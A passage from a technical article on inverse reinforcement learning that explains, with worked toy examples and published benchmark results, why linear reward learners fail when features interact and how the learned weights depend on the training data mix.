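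They show that a set of acceptable policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. "Music in exactly one room" can't be described this way, because what is allowed in the kitchen depends on the choice in the hall. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be the only optimal policy either, because if all three moves are allowed, playing rock every time is also optimal.

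### Does a larger state solve the problem?

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They begin with preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

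- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

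Preferences that satisfy these four have a utility u for every history. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which concerns two histories A and B that begin with the same added step t:

u(t,A) − u(t,B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The discount γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. Under the axiom, an earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount represents a preference exactly when all five axioms hold.

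The owner who wants music in exactly one room breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be silence in the kitchen and B be music there. The owner prefers A after music in the hall and B after silence in the hall, which is a context reversal where the context is what happened earlier. The left side of the equation therefore changes sign, but the right side can't because γ(t) is never negative.

Abel and colleagues' other kind of counterexample involves policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that people compare policies only by the histories they produce. This excludes little of importance, since nobody could observe the difference between such policies.

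Later work by Abel and others resolves the music example by constructing a larger state. Suppose the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, and the reward is 1 whenever the robot now does the opposite. The best policies then play music in exactly one room.

The reply is correct, but the original limit still holds for any fixed description of the state. People can break the fifth axiom without being confused in the way that circular preferences might suggest. Someone who wants primer before paint breaks it if the observations omit the primer, and can satisfy it once the observations include the primer. Bowling and colleagues also note that the first four axioms are always enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, though an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute that reward. An IRL program still has to discover what to record.

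Some preferences cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the whole history. The dog walker considers "always the first dog" and "always the second dog" equally bad, but prefers a single coin toss between the two policies because it gives each dog an expected total of 5. This violates independence, which requires that mixing each policy equally with "always the second dog" leave them equally bad. No reward on histories can express this preference, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If the dog walker instead wants the walks to be balanced in every history, the single toss is no improvement, and a reward that can use a record of past walks is enough.

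Strict priority breaks continuity. If route C ranks below A and above B, continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as C. No such gamble exists here, because even a tiny chance of A makes the gamble better than C, and B alone is worse. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences like this need two rewards, compared in order of priority. Optimal policies then keep many of the useful properties they have with a single reward.

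### Other ways to write down a goal

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a reward function as an expression in a language and the preference ordering as its meaning. Two rewards can have the same meaning, and some orderings have no Markov reward that expresses them. This raises the question of whether a different language could express those orderings.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 such languages, pair by pair, by the rankings of policies they can produce. Reward machines, which add a finite memory to the reward, are one of them. Two others are:

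- Linear temporal logic, in which a formula such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never touch lava" is true or false of a whole path. A policy's score is the probability that the formula is true.
- Outer nonlinear rewards, which compute the expected total of a Markov reward and then apply any function to it.

Each of the three can express a ranking that neither of the others can.

Suppose a robot steps to its goal with probability p at each moment and otherwise waits. If p is above zero, the robot is certain to arrive eventually, so the score for "eventually reach the goal" is 0 when p is zero and jumps to 1 for any larger p. A reward machine with discounting can't produce that jump, because a slight change in a policy changes the policy's value only slightly. But a reward machine can strictly rank three paths that each occur with certainty, by giving them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, while a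 formula can't because it scores each path either 0 or 1.

An outer nonlinear reward can express "follow this path with probability at least one half, and anything beyond that makes no difference". The other two languages average over paths, so if raising the path's probability improves the score below one half, it also improves the score above one half. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call such a preference faulty, because with finitely many possible paths, any ranking of gambles that no utility on whole paths can express must break continuity or independence.

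The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state, and it doesn't measure how hard each language is to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can, in general, efficiently optimise objectives written in the most expressive languages.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), reward machines in their usual form also can't represent noisy rewards, because they output exact numbers. In a mining task, for example, a machine can remember whether the agent collected gold or platinum, but it has to give a fixed reward for each, such as 1 and 1.1. Noise with a fixed average doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total reward. But a program that tries to infer the machine from observed rewards could mistake the random variation for a dependence on the past.

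## What does a linear learner recover instead?

An engineer who runs a linear learner usually doesn't know whether suitable weights exist. If none do, requiring the learner to explain the behaviour exactly won't produce a useful reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers environments whose transitions are linear in the features. In these environments, if no weights separate the expert's actions from the alternatives at any stage of the task, the only linear reward that makes the expert optimal is zero everywhere, which makes every other behaviour optimal too.

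Most practical methods minimise some measure of error, so they return a set of weights even when none fits well. The weights depend on the measure, and often on which situations were most common in the recordings.

### Feature matching

Suppose someone airs a room with the heating off and heats it with the window closed. Let a be 1 when the window is open and b be 1 when the heating is off, with both 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 per step when a and b match and 0 when they don't. The double difference, r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0), is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. It is 0 for any weighted sum of a and b, so no weights fit.

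Suppose the person spends half the time at (1,1) and half at (0,0), so each feature averages 0.5. A program gets the same averages if it spends half its time at (1,0), heating the room with the window open, and half at (0,1), with the heating off and the window closed. But the program earns 0 per step, while the person earns 1.

The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng can end up with either policy. It works as follows:

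1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is close enough to zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer can inspect the policies on the list and choose one. Alternatively, the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

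Suppose the program can put the room in any of the four states at each step, and its first policy is to stay at (0,0). The weights in step 2 are then positive and equal, and the best policy for them is to stay at (1,1). No weights can now make the person look better than both policies, because the person's averages are halfway between theirs. The program stops with a margin of zero, mixes the two policies equally and earns 1 per step. But if the first policy is to stay at (1,0), the second is to stay at (0,1), and their equal mixture earns 0 per step, even though the final margin is also zero.

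An engineer who inspected the list in the unlucky case would find two policies, both worthless. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of rounds holds whether or not the true reward is linear, so finishing is no evidence that the algorithm has worked.

Abbeel and Ng say that performance degrades gracefully when the true reward isn't quite linear. If the reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the weights miss, two policies with the same feature expectations get the same total from the first part and can differ only through e(s). If e(s) always lies between −E and E, the policies' rewards differ by at most 2E per step. This is reassuring when the interaction is small. If mismatched states were worth 0.9 instead of 0, E could be as low as 0.05, which would limit the loss to 0.1 per step.

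For the original room, the smallest possible E is 0.5, even with a constant added to the weighted sum. The weighted sum has a double difference of zero, so the full double difference of 2 must come from the values of e(s) in four states. The loss is then limited to 1 per step, which is exactly what the unlucky mixture loses.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe feature matching as a contest against a critic. The critic picks the linear reward, with weights of bounded size, that makes the learned policy look worst compared with the expert. The largest gap it can find is the distance between the two feature expectations:

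max over |w| ≤ 1 of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) = |μ_E − μ(π)|.

If a policy's average feature values match the demonstrator's, it does as well as the demonstrator under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features. The person in the room has preferences that no such sum can express, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Ho and colleagues also describe a variant by Syed and Schapire that allows only non-negative weights adding up to 1. It looks for the policy whose smallest margin over the expert on any feature is as large as possible. This can improve on a clumsy demonstrator if more of each feature is better. However, the tea drinker who likes sugar or honey but not both alternates between them, so each feature averages 0.5. If the engineer treats both features as desirable, the learned policy puts sugar and honey in every cup, which beats the drinker by 0.5 on each feature but makes tea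 they dislike.

### Maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues also matches feature averages, but it chooses the distribution over paths that shows no preferences beyond them. In practice, the program adjusts the weights by repeated small steps in the direction

demonstrated feature totals − totals expected under the current weights,

and stops when the difference is zero. When actions have certain outcomes, the measure of fit has a single peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the policy as it did with feature matching.

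In the room example, suppose again that all four states are equally easy to reach. With both weights at zero, the program visits each state a quarter of the time, so each feature averages 0.5. The recordings have the same averages, so both weights stay at zero. The resulting policy is in a matching state half of the time and earns 0.5 per step.

Under these conditions, maximum entropy always makes the features independent. The probability of a state is proportional to

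exp(w₁a + w₂b) = exp(w₁a)·exp(w₂b),

so the state of the window carries no information about the heating. If the person had spent 80% of the time at (1,1) and 20% at (0,0), the learned policy would open the window 80% of the time and, independently, turn off the heating 80% of the time. The two would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

An engineer can also discard the random policy, keep the learned weights and have a planner find the best behaviour for them. In the 80% case, this greedy version would earn 1 per step, because both weights are about 1.39 and the planner would stay at (1,1). When both weights are zero, every policy is tied, so the planner's reward could be anything from 0 to 1.

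### A driver who speeds only away from the police

Now suppose a driver values speeding at 1 when no police are nearby and at −1 beside a police car, and values not speeding at 0. Police are nearby a fraction q of the time, whatever the driver does. The driver always chooses correctly, speeding exactly when no police are nearby, and so earns an average of 1 − q per step.

Because the police appear by chance, the appropriate method is maximum causal entropy, a later version for environments with random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Suppose the features are "speeding" and "police nearby". The weight on police adds the same amount to both of the driver's options, so it cancels. If w is the weight on speeding, the model's probability of speeding is

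e^w / (1 + e^w)

in both contexts. The driver speeds 1 − q of the time overall, and the model matches this when

w = ln((1 − q)/q).

With q = 0.2, the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. The learned policy speeds with probability 0.8 everywhere, including beside police cars. Its reward per step is (1 − q)² − q(1 − q), which is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. The greedy version always speeds and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with the driver's 0.8. The table gives the results for other roads.

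| Share of time near police | Learned weight on speeding | Learned random policy earns | Greedy version earns | Driver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.39 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.1 |

The greedy version always speeds when q is below 0.5, even beside the police, and never speeds when q is above 0.5, even on the open road. Its loss is therefore the smaller of q and 1 − q. With equal stakes of 1 and −1, no policy that ignores the police could do better on the road where the program was trained, so the learned weight is a sensible compromise for that road.

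The learned weight causes problems when an engineer reuses it on a road with a different q. If the weight learned at q = 0.2 goes into a car on a road where q = 0.9, the greedy policy still speeds all the time and earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per step. The best possible reward there is 0.1, and a car that never sped would get 0. Conversely, a weight learned at q = 0.9 keeps the car slow on a road where the driver would earn 0.8.

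The driver has the same preference in every row of the table and never makes a mistake, yet the learned weight ranges from 2.20 to −2.20. The weight reflects the mix of situations in the training data as much as the driver's preference.

The weight also doesn't measure how much the driver minds speeding beside the police. If speeding there were worth −5 instead of −1, the driver would behave the same way and the program would learn the same weight. At q = 0.2, the greedy version would then earn 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 per step, which is worse than never speeding.

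### Mistaking consistency for noise

At q = 0.2, the learned model describes someone who likes speeding but, seemingly at random, does not speed 20% of the time. Whether police are present perfectly predicts when this happens.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) analyses a general version of this problem. The expert's reward depends on a full list of features, but the learner sees only a projection of that list, such as one that leaves out "speeding near police". An optimal expert's feature expectation lies on the boundary of what is achievable in the full feature space, but after the projection it can lie in the interior, where the expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner considers. The driver's overall rate of speeding, for example, is 0.8, but a nonzero weight on speeding could make only a rate of 0 or 1 optimal.

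Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies a different error, in which the learner searches the right set of rewards but has the wrong model of how people act on them. It finds that a slight mistake in that model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error. A better model of the driver's mistakes wouldn't help here, because the driver makes none.

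### Maximum margin with slack

When no weights give every demonstration the required margin over the alternatives, the method of Ratliff and colleagues allows shortfalls, called slack, and charges a penalty for them. For the driver, let the required margin be 1 at every moment. The program then minimises

(1 − q)·max(0, 1 − w) + q·max(0, 1 + w) + (λ/2)w².

The first term is the slack on the open road, where matching the demonstration requires a weight of at least 1. The second is the slack beside the police, where matching it requires a weight of −1 or less. The last term, scaled by λ, keeps the weight small.

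At q = 0.2, raising w from 0 to 1 reduces the first term by 0.8 and increases the second by 0.2. Raising it further only increases the total. If λ is small, the program therefore learns w = 1, which leaves a slack of 2 at every moment beside the police. When q is above 0.5, it learns w = −1. In effect, the program finds the action taken in most of the recorded moments and applies it everywhere. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, changes the weight at q = 0.2 to about 0.6 but leaves the greedy policy the same.

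Ratliff and colleagues suggest that an engineer who knows certain actions are bad can require a larger margin against them. Suppose the engineer requires a margin of 5 against speeding near the police. With ordinary slack, the second term becomes q·max(0, 5 + w). This is larger than before but still rises by q for each unit of w, so the solution is again w = 1 and the larger margin has no effect. With squared slack, the weight falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the car never speeds, even on an empty road, where the engineer did not ask for a larger margin.

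In the room example, the method returns zero for both weights, as maximum entropy does. Any weights that reduce the slack at (1,1) increase it by at least as much at (0,0).

Ziebart and colleagues said this method has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives. They said this happens quite often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out part of the state. The driver is a third case, in which the demonstrations are perfect and the state includes the police, but the weighted sum can't make the value of speed depend on the police.

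### Bayesian IRL

Instead of choosing one reward, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for each possible reward. They start with a prior, which gives the probabilities before seeing any behaviour. They then assume that the expert chooses actions with probabilities

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)),

where Q\* is the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and α is the program's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Multiplying the prior by the probability of all the recorded actions, and rescaling, gives the posterior. To act, the program finds the best policy for the average reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss.

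Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in its original form, gives each state its own reward, so it is a linear learner only if the engineer uses a prior that covers only weights on features. The choice of prior matters because a prior can make interactions between features unlikely without ruling them out. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used one meant to reflect that states differing in a single feature tend to have similar rewards. Enough evidence can overcome such a prior, but no evidence can overcome one restricted to weighted sums, because it gives every interaction a probability of zero.

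With the restricted prior, the posterior for the driver gathers around

w = ln((1 − q)/q)/α.

This is the maximum-entropy weight again, divided by α. The distribution over the weight narrows as the number of recorded moments n grows, with a standard deviation of about 1/(α√(nq(1 − q))). With α = 1 and q = 0.2, that is 0.25 after 100 moments and 0.025 after 10,000. The driver slows down beside the police in about 2,000 of those 10,000 moments, yet the program assigns almost all its probability to weights on speeding between 1.3 and 1.5, which make speeding everywhere the best policy.

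The posterior correctly gives the probability of each weight assuming that one of them is right, so it doesn't include the possibility that none of them is.

Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL agree about the driver only because each decision is independent of the others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. Bayesian IRL's action model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, because it divides the probability equally between the two roads out of A, then again where the shared road splits. The two methods can therefore infer different weights from the same recordings.

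Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, fit the expert's actions more directly. Their program adjusts the reward until the resulting policy has the smallest squared difference from the expert's, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume the engineer knows features whose weighted sums include the true reward, and their method coped much better than Abbeel and Ng's when they added random noise to the features. For the driver, however, it has to choose a single probability p of speeding that minimises

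(1 − q)(1 − p)² + qp²,

and the answer is p = 1 − q, exactly as before. Fitting actions instead of averages makes no difference if the reward can't tell the two contexts apart.

### Pairwise comparisons

An engineer can also fit a reward to people's choices between two options, using the logistic Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this model is wrong, training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's true choice probabilities and the model's, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

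If some reward reproduces all the choice probabilities, the counts for each pair don't affect the ideal answer. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs the model gets right.

Suppose the driver answers questions about whether to speed in a given situation, and their choices follow the logistic formula with the true rewards. They choose speeding 73% of the time on an open road and 27% of the time beside the police. A single weight has to match the average over all the questions. If 20% of the questions mention police, the average is 64% and the weight is 0.57. If 90% do, the average is 32% and the weight is −0.78. The driver's answers to each question follow the same probabilities in both cases, so the learned preference reversed only because the engineer chose a different mix of questions.

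The torch and batteries, worth 1 together and 0 otherwise, give a similar result. If the person already has batteries in every question about the torch, the torch's learned weight is 1. If they have batteries in none of the questions, the weight is 0, and if they have them in half, it is about 0.47. In that last case, the program assigns a value of about 0.47 to a torch without batteries, although such a torch gives no light.

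*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that score text. If many preferred answers in the training data are detailed or polite, the model may learn to give those qualities more weight for all requests, including those where they are irrelevant.

Misfit can even reverse a ranking when most people answer every question correctly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models people who notice some differences more easily than others. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, but the fitted reward ranks B above A, although the better option wins a majority in every pair. The following numbers have the same effect:

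| Pair | Better option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 52% |
| A and C | A | 52% |
| B and C | B | 62% |

When each pair appears equally often, the logistic model ranks options by the sum of their win rates against the other options. A's sum is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 and B's is 0.48 + 0.62 = 1.10, so B ranks first. If the engineer asked about A and B far more often than the other pairs, A would rank first.

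The cause here is limited attention, which would remain even if each option had its own feature. But the fit still has to average over the answers, as it did for the driver, because no single set of scores can explain them all.

### Why more data doesn't correct the weights

A learned weight can be wrong by chance, since a short recording may contain unusually many or few police cars. More data reduces this error. The weight can also be wrong because the learner can't express the person's preference, and more data doesn't change the distance between that preference and the closest one the learner can express. With unlimited data from the road where q = 0.2, the weight on speeding converges to 1.39. Xing makes the corresponding point about comparisons, where the target of the fit can be wrong even with unlimited answers.

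Recording the driver on a wider range of roads changes the learned weight but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the engineer combines equal amounts of data from roads with q = 0.2 and q = 0.9. Police are now nearby 55% of the time, and the weight becomes ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, so the greedy policy never speeds. On the first road it loses 0.8 per step, compared with 0.2 under the old policy. On the second it loses 0.1, compared with 0.9. The total loss is slightly smaller, but the car now drives slowly on the first road, where the driver would speed most of the time.

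*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) explains what a learner would need to benefit from the extra recordings by analysing maximum causal entropy IRL followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the learner may choose any cost for each pair of state and action, with no penalty for complicated choices, its final policy takes every action in every state exactly as often as the expert does. It would keep the window and heating matched and slow down beside the police. If the costs must be linear in the features, the learner matches only the expert's feature averages.

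Ho and Ermon describe the restriction as forcing the expert's policy to be encoded as a cost in the class. If no cost in the class explains the behaviour well, the behaviour can't be recovered from the encoding. For the driver, the encoding is a single number for speeding. A longer recording determines that number more precisely, but the number still can't represent the effect of the police.

Removing the restriction altogether also causes a problem. In a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves out most pairs of state and action. Ho and Ermon point out that a program that matched the recordings exactly would never produce any of those pairs, because the expert hadn't happened to demonstrate them. A linear learner can act in unfamiliar states because it assumes that each feature has the same effect there as in the recordings, but that assumption also makes the car speed past the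 police.

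## How badly does the resulting policy behave?

A linear learner can copy an expert perfectly in one environment and then make a predictable mistake in the next. Suppose a torch costs 0.3 and batteries cost 0.3. Together they are worth 1, but either alone is worth nothing. In a shop that sells both, an expert buys both, for a net gain of 0.4.

The program knows the prices and looks for a weight on owning a torch, w_T, and a weight on owning batteries, w_B. To explain the purchase strictly, buying both must score higher than buying only the torch:

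w_T + w_B − 0.6 > w_T − 0.3, which means w_B > 0.3.

Comparing the expert's choice with buying only the batteries gives w_T > 0.3 in the same way. Weights of 0.5 each, for instance, satisfy both inequalities. A program with these weights buys both items, as the expert did, and does equally well. A thousand more recordings from the same shop would not reveal a problem.

In a shop that has run out of batteries, the torch alone scores w_T − 0.3. This is positive, so the program spends 0.3 on a torch that gives no light, while the expert would have bought nothing.

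Many weights fit the expert's purchase, but choosing a different one would not help with the torch, because all of them are above 0.3. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) criticises methods that pick one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily, because they often fail in new environments, and develops methods that average over the fitting rewards instead. Averaging would not help with the torch either, because the average of these weights is also above 0.3.

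When two items are substitutes, the program buys too little instead of too much, and the loss can be larger. Suppose a torch with batteries included costs 0.2 and a lantern costs 0.3. Either one gives light worth 1, and having both adds nothing. The expert buys only the torch. To explain why the expert didn't also buy the lantern, the program must give the lantern a weight below 0.3. In a shop that sells only lanterns, the program therefore buys nothing and loses the net gain of 0.7 that a lantern would have provided.

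The double difference gives the size of the error when three of the four combinations are known. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the true reward is linear in p features, about p + 1 well-chosen examples can in principle be enough to generalise to all the others. With two yes-or-no features, that means three states. Their values determine the constant and both weights, and the weighted sum then predicts

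r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1) − r(0,0).

The prediction misses the true value by exactly the double difference. The highway driver's rewards were 5 at half speed, with or without police nearby, and 10 at top speed on an open road. A linear learner given these rewards predicts a reward of 10 for top speed beside a police car, but the true reward is −10.

### Measuring the loss

Most experiments on this question report the expected value difference. Levine and colleagues compute it in their 2011 paper as follows:

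1. Find the best deterministic policy for the learned reward.
2. Work out how much true reward that policy collects, on average and with discounting.
3. Subtract this from what the truly best policy collects.

For the torch, the expected value difference is 0 in the shop where the program learned and 0.3 in the shop without batteries. Researchers test transfer by repeating the calculation in new environments with the same features. This requires knowing the true reward, so they mostly use artificial tasks whose reward they wrote themselves.

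The limit of 2E per step from feature matching applies here too. If the learned weighted sum is within E of the true reward in every state, then

expected value difference ≤ 2E/(1−γ).

The bound holds in any environment where the error is at most E in every state. Good behaviour during training is no evidence that the error is this small everywhere, because the expert may never have entered the states where it is large.

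*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound that uses the average error in the estimated long-run value of each action, instead of the worst error. The average is over a reference distribution of situations in the new environment. The bound also contains a factor that grows with the square root of κ, the largest ratio of how often the best policy reaches a situation to how often the reference distribution includes it. If the best policy reaches situations that the reference distribution leaves out, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

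### Slow cars on a simulated highway

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) compared their learner, which builds conjunctions of simple features, with linear methods on the three-lane highway. The car has four speeds, from 1 to 4. Both experts like to drive fast, but the "lawful" expert avoids high speeds in the right lane and the "outlaw" expert avoids them near police cars. Both preferences are interactions between speed and another feature.

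The supplement that Levine and colleagues published with the paper gives these results:

| Method | Lawful: mispredictions | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredictions | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| Conjunction learner | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| Linear maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.054 | 39.3% | 1.055 |
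| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |
| Boosted maximum margin | 27.2% | 1.068 | 26.7% | 1.056 |
| Boosted, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |

Both linear methods drove at almost the lowest speed, barely faster than the random baseline. Yet on the lawful task, linear maximum-margin planning mispredicted only about four percentage points more of the expert's actions than the conjunction learner did. Methods with similar error rates can therefore drive very differently.

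A weighted sum can produce better behavior than crawling. The features include an indicator for each speed, so an engineer could put a positive weight on speed 2 and zero on everything else. The car would then drive at speed 2 everywhere, which is much closer to both experts' averages than crawling is and never breaks either rule. The linear programs didn't find this compromise, so something besides the linear form must have limited them.

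The boosted method's results support this reading. The method starts with a weighted sum and then adds features, which are small decision trees trained to distinguish the expert's states from those the current policy visits. The trees were up to five levels deep, so they could easily express "fast and near police". But the boosted method averaged 1.068 on the lawful task, the same as the linear version. Levine and colleagues say that the many irrelevant features, such as distances to vehicles the expert doesn't care about, overwhelmed the algorithm.

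When the boosted method began with a single relevant feature, the indicator for speed 1, its average speed on the lawful task rose to 2.410, the same as the expert's. The videos show that it still sometimes sped in the right lane, and on the outlaw task it often sped near police cars. When it began with the middle-lane indicator instead, it averaged 1.503 on the lawful task and drove at speed 4 in the right lane. So average speed isn't a reliable measure of success either, because a program can match the expert's average and still break the rule the expert follows.

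### Why a linear car may never pass the police

The videos may help explain the slow cars. In them, the policy from linear maximum-margin planning drives a short distance and then settles at speed 1. The car's top speed in the 2011 version of the simulator is four times the speed of traffic, so speed 1 is the speed of traffic. At that speed, the car's distances to the other vehicles stop changing.

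A small calculation shows how a linear reward could lead to this. A weighted sum can't make speed worth less near the police, but it can make a car slow down there by adding a bonus for being near them. Suppose the reward is the car's speed, plus a bonus p whenever a police car is within two car-lengths, so the stretch that earns the bonus is four car-lengths long. The car can choose speeds 1, 2 or 3. At speed 2 it gains one length per step on the traffic and takes four steps to pass. At speed 3 it passes in two steps and spends the other two on the open road.

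- Passing slowly scores 4 × (2 + p) = 8 + 4p.
- Passing fast scores 2 × (3 + p) + 2 × 3 = 12 + 2p.

Passing slowly is better only if p is more than 2. But then driving at speed 1 beside the police car scores 1 + p at every step, which is more than the 3 available on the open road, so the car should never leave. Discounting with γ = 0.9 doesn't change the outcome. Depending on the bonus, the best policy either speeds past the police car or never passes it, so no bonus makes the car slow down, pass and speed up again as the expert does.

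The same argument applies to a bonus for any other place in the traffic, such as just behind a motorcycle. If a program has dozens of irrelevant distance features and gives some of them the wrong weights, it may well create such a bonus by accident. This would fit the explanation based on irrelevant features, though the published results don't establish that this happened.

### Objectworld

In 2011, Levine and colleagues compared linear maximum-entropy IRL with a method that models the reward as a Gaussian process. This is a flexible function that gives similar rewards to states with similar values of the relevant features. One of their two main tests was objectworld, the grid of coloured objects where cells near both of two colours are good and cells near only the first are bad.

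Let a be 1 within three cells of the first colour, and b be 1 within two cells of the second. If the good cells are worth 1 and the bad ones −1, the values are

r(1,1) = 1, r(1,0) = −1, r(0,1) = 0, r(0,0) = 0,

and the double difference is 2. This is a context reversal, because the first colour is good near the second colour and bad elsewhere.

Whatever weight a linear learner gives to the first colour, it gets part of the map wrong. With a positive weight, it prefers cells worth −1 to neutral ones. With a negative weight, it prefers cells near only the second colour, which are worth 0, to cells near both, which are worth 1. With a weight of zero, it gives both kinds of cell in each pair the same score. Splitting each distance into many indicators doesn't help, because each indicator still concerns only one colour.

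The grid had 32 × 32 cells. At each step the program could move in one of four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. The researchers used between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. They repeated every test eight times with new random grids, and tried each learned reward on four more grids with the objects in new places.

With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true one. The linear method improved with more data but never caught up. It did worse still when the features were raw distances instead of indicators. A single weight on raw distance can't express "within three cells", so part of this extra loss comes from how reward varies with distance to each colour, not from the interaction.

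### The police task

The other test was the police task, in which a highway driver goes fast except near police vehicles. The roads were 64 car-lengths long, and the programs learned from 2 to 64 demonstrations of 32 steps each.

With indicator features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than the other methods on the road where they had learned, but much better on new roads. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other methods had learned a reasonable reward for the original road but had expressed it in the wrong features. For example, if the police cars on one road happen to travel near motorcycles, weights on the distance to motorcycles can help reproduce the demonstrations. On a road where the two travel apart, the same weights are useless or harmful.

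One would expect a linear learner to show a large gap on new roads, but other faults can produce one too. The older methods included the conjunction learner from 2010, which can express "fast and near police". Levine and colleagues say on their poster that the earlier methods in general did worse in the transfer tests. The conjunction learner assumes that the expert never makes mistakes, and these demonstrations included many.

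The researchers also tested the methods on between 2 and 16 demonstrations recorded from people driving in the simulator. The Gaussian process did about as well with these as with artificial ones. The researchers mapped the reward each method assigned to driving at top speed at each point on the road. The Gaussian process correctly penalised this near police vehicles, but the older methods didn't capture the penalty properly.

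Levine and colleagues say they chose their tests to be hard for methods that use weighted sums. They expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as their own method when the true reward is linear in the features an engineer already has. The experiments show how a linear learner can fail when features interact, but they can't show how often it would fail on tasks that weren't chosen to be hard for it.

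*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) repeated the police task with a top speed of three times the speed of traffic. It also measured how likely each learned policy was to speed near the police, which tests the rule more directly than a total score does. The paper's own method, which stacks two Gaussian processes, had the lowest probability of speeding. This method and the single Gaussian process both came closer to the best possible policy than the linear methods did.

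### Binaryworld

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a harder test, called binaryworld. Every cell on a grid is randomly blue or red. A cell's nine features are the colours of the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Jin and colleagues use rewards of 1 and −1.

No single cell's colour matters much here, and one can calculate how little a weighted sum can do. Let k be the number of blue cells in a block. In a random block, k is 4 with probability 126/512, and it is 5 with the same probability. The variance of k is 9/4. All nine cells play the same role, so the best least-squares fit gives each the same weight:

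Cov(r, k) / Var(k) = −(126/512) / (9/4) ≈ −0.109.

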